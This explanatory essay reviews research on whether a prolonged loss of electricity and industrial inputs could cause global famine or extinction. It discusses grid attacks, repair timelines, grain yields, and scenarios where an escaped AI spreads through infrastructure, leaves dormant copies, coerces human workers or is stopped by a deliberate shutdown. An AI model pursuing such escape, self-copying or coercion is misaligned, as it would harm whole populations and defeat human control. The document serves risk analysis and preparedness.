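People could starve long before the grain ran out. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* models how food moves through the United States, linking the grid to fuel, the internet, transport and the workforce. The paper tests the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. If a cyberattack severely damaged the American grid and repairs took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but sharing the food fairly would probably still give everyone enough calories. If an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion knocked out most of the country's grid and recovery took a year, famine could follow.

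So the halt would probably have to last at least several months to cause mass famine in a country with large stocks. Countries that import most of their food could face mass famine much sooner.

### Repair and manual operation

Preventing repairs for that long may be the hardest condition to meet, because people could start supplying farms again without restoring normal service. Gas-based ammonia plants use about 80 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne and coal-based plants about 1,000, so running all the world's ammonia plants takes roughly 60 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 0.2% of the electricity the world generates. The plants would also need gas or coal, and the mines, pipelines and railways that supply them need power too. But a government that recovered even a tenth of its electricity could do a lot for the next harvest if it gave farming priority.

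An attacker would therefore have to keep interfering with repairs in many countries, including improvised ones, for months or years. Physical damage would make this easier, since large transformers take a year or more to replace. Engineers could work around some purely digital damage by disconnecting the computerized controls and running the equipment by hand, though many plants may no longer have the staff or manual controls to do so.

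RAND also explored how prepared the American government would be. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which 11–14 people played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, uncontrolled AI agents had spread through digital systems worldwide and disrupted infrastructure such as water and power. Many players thought the country's present capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan written before the crisis. The scenario began with the agents already out of control, so the exercises are evidence about preparedness but not about whether an AI could get that far.

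Multiplying the probabilities of the four conditions as if they were independent would probably give too low an answer, because an AI able to stop most of the world's grids would probably also be good at obstructing repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate a probability, and argue that each step needs its own evidence.

### An AI needs electricity too

An AI that shut down the world's power would also shut down its own computers. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this objection to the idea of an AI suddenly killing everyone. People run the power stations, replace broken parts and make the chips, so an AI that killed them all would also destroy itself. Vermeer's team likewise concluded that an AI trying to cause human extinction would fail unless it could keep operating without people.

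In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test for this, which asks whether AI systems could maintain their power and chip supply and keep making more copies of themselves if every human dropped dead. Cotra thought they clearly could not yet. In a later conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics, disagree about when they could. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, mainly because he thinks robots that are cheap, durable and dexterous enough would take so long to develop and build.

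One reply to the objection is that an AI might not care about its own survival, although AI Impacts points out that it would then also have less reason to seize power. It might practise running its own supply chain first, but people would be more likely to notice that than a hidden plan. It might also force or persuade people to work for it. Cotra thinks a few thousand workers might eventually be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions. Either number is a tiny fraction of humanity, so an AI's dependence on some people would not protect everyone else.

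An AI also wouldn't need to be fully self-sufficient to outlast a famine. AI Impacts puts the life of the processors at about five to seven years, longer than the world's grain would last, so the AI could go without new chips for that time if some data centres kept their power. But some power stations would then still be running, and the halt would be easier to undo because the people operating them could try to supply farms and factories or cut off the AI.

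### People might cut the power themselves

The self-dependence objection doesn't apply if people cause the halt. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that people might deliberately shut off the world's electricity to stop an AI that had escaped control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) includes such a step at the most severe level of its scale of responses, where governments shut down power and production and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

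Such a shutdown could last a long time. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore the infrastructure before eliminating the threat, they will face the same situation again, and a hostile AI might leave dormant copies of itself behind. Governments might then have to choose between keeping the power off through a planting season and risking the AI's return.

Leaders who ordered an emergency shutdown would still have more control than the victims of an attack. They could leave some fertilizer plants running, reserve diesel for farms and perhaps choose when to begin. Gruetzemacher makes food supply a priority for advance preparation because he argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it.

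### Time to respond

Famine kills more slowly than most imagined AI attacks. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that unless an AI could kill everyone at once, people would have time to retaliate. Even if these inputs stopped completely, the world would have months of food in store. During that time, people could attack the AI's data centres, which would be large, fixed and dependent on power.

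How much this helps depends on how people use the time. In the RAND exercises, players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Attacking China's interests would have ruined any chance of working with it against the AI. Delay also uses up food. If farmers kept feeding grain to animals as usual through three months of confusion, the animals would eat enough grain to feed the world for about six weeks.

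Farmers would need longer than governments to adapt, but they could eventually grow a lot without industry. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that pre-industrial farming yielded about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare and say this could feed everyone. By a rough calculation, that yield on 1.5 billion hectares would produce 1.95 billion dry tonnes, or about 2.2 billion tonnes at the normal moisture of grain. That is almost exactly what 8.3 billion people would need if they ate only grain. Farmers would have to grow staple foods on all the cropland, and people would have to get the food to wherever it was needed. Training the animals and making the tools would take years, so this harvest would come too late for many people.

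### Famine and extinction

The lowest harvest estimated here, five years into a permanent halt, is 660 million tonnes of cereals, or 22% of normal production. At 264 kg per person a year, that would feed 2.5 billion people on grain alone, which is more than were alive in 1900 but 5.8 billion fewer than are alive today. Other foods would raise the number, while war, disease and failed transport could lower it a great deal.

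Famine also tends to limit itself because each death leaves more food for the survivors, provided enough of them can still farm. Regions that use few inputs would lose the least, and many of their farmers already save seed and work by hand. This is a strong argument against extinction but a much weaker one against mass famine, because most people live in places that depend on inputs or imported food. Vermeer writes that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, so a famine would have to kill nearly everyone in every farming and fishing community on Earth to cause extinction.

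Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish three permanent losses: extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, and the loss of human control over the future. They stress that widespread infrastructure failure does not by itself establish any of the three. Denkenberger and colleagues also think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause extinction directly. They worry more that survivors might be unable to rebuild because earlier generations have used up the easily reached fuels and ores, or technical knowledge has been lost. A supervolcano or an asteroid could then kill a population that no longer had the means to protect itself.

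The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that killing everyone is the wrong standard for judging AI. It notes that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that won control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. But an AI with that much power would have little need to starve people first, and if it still relied on human workers, a worldwide famine would endanger its supplies.
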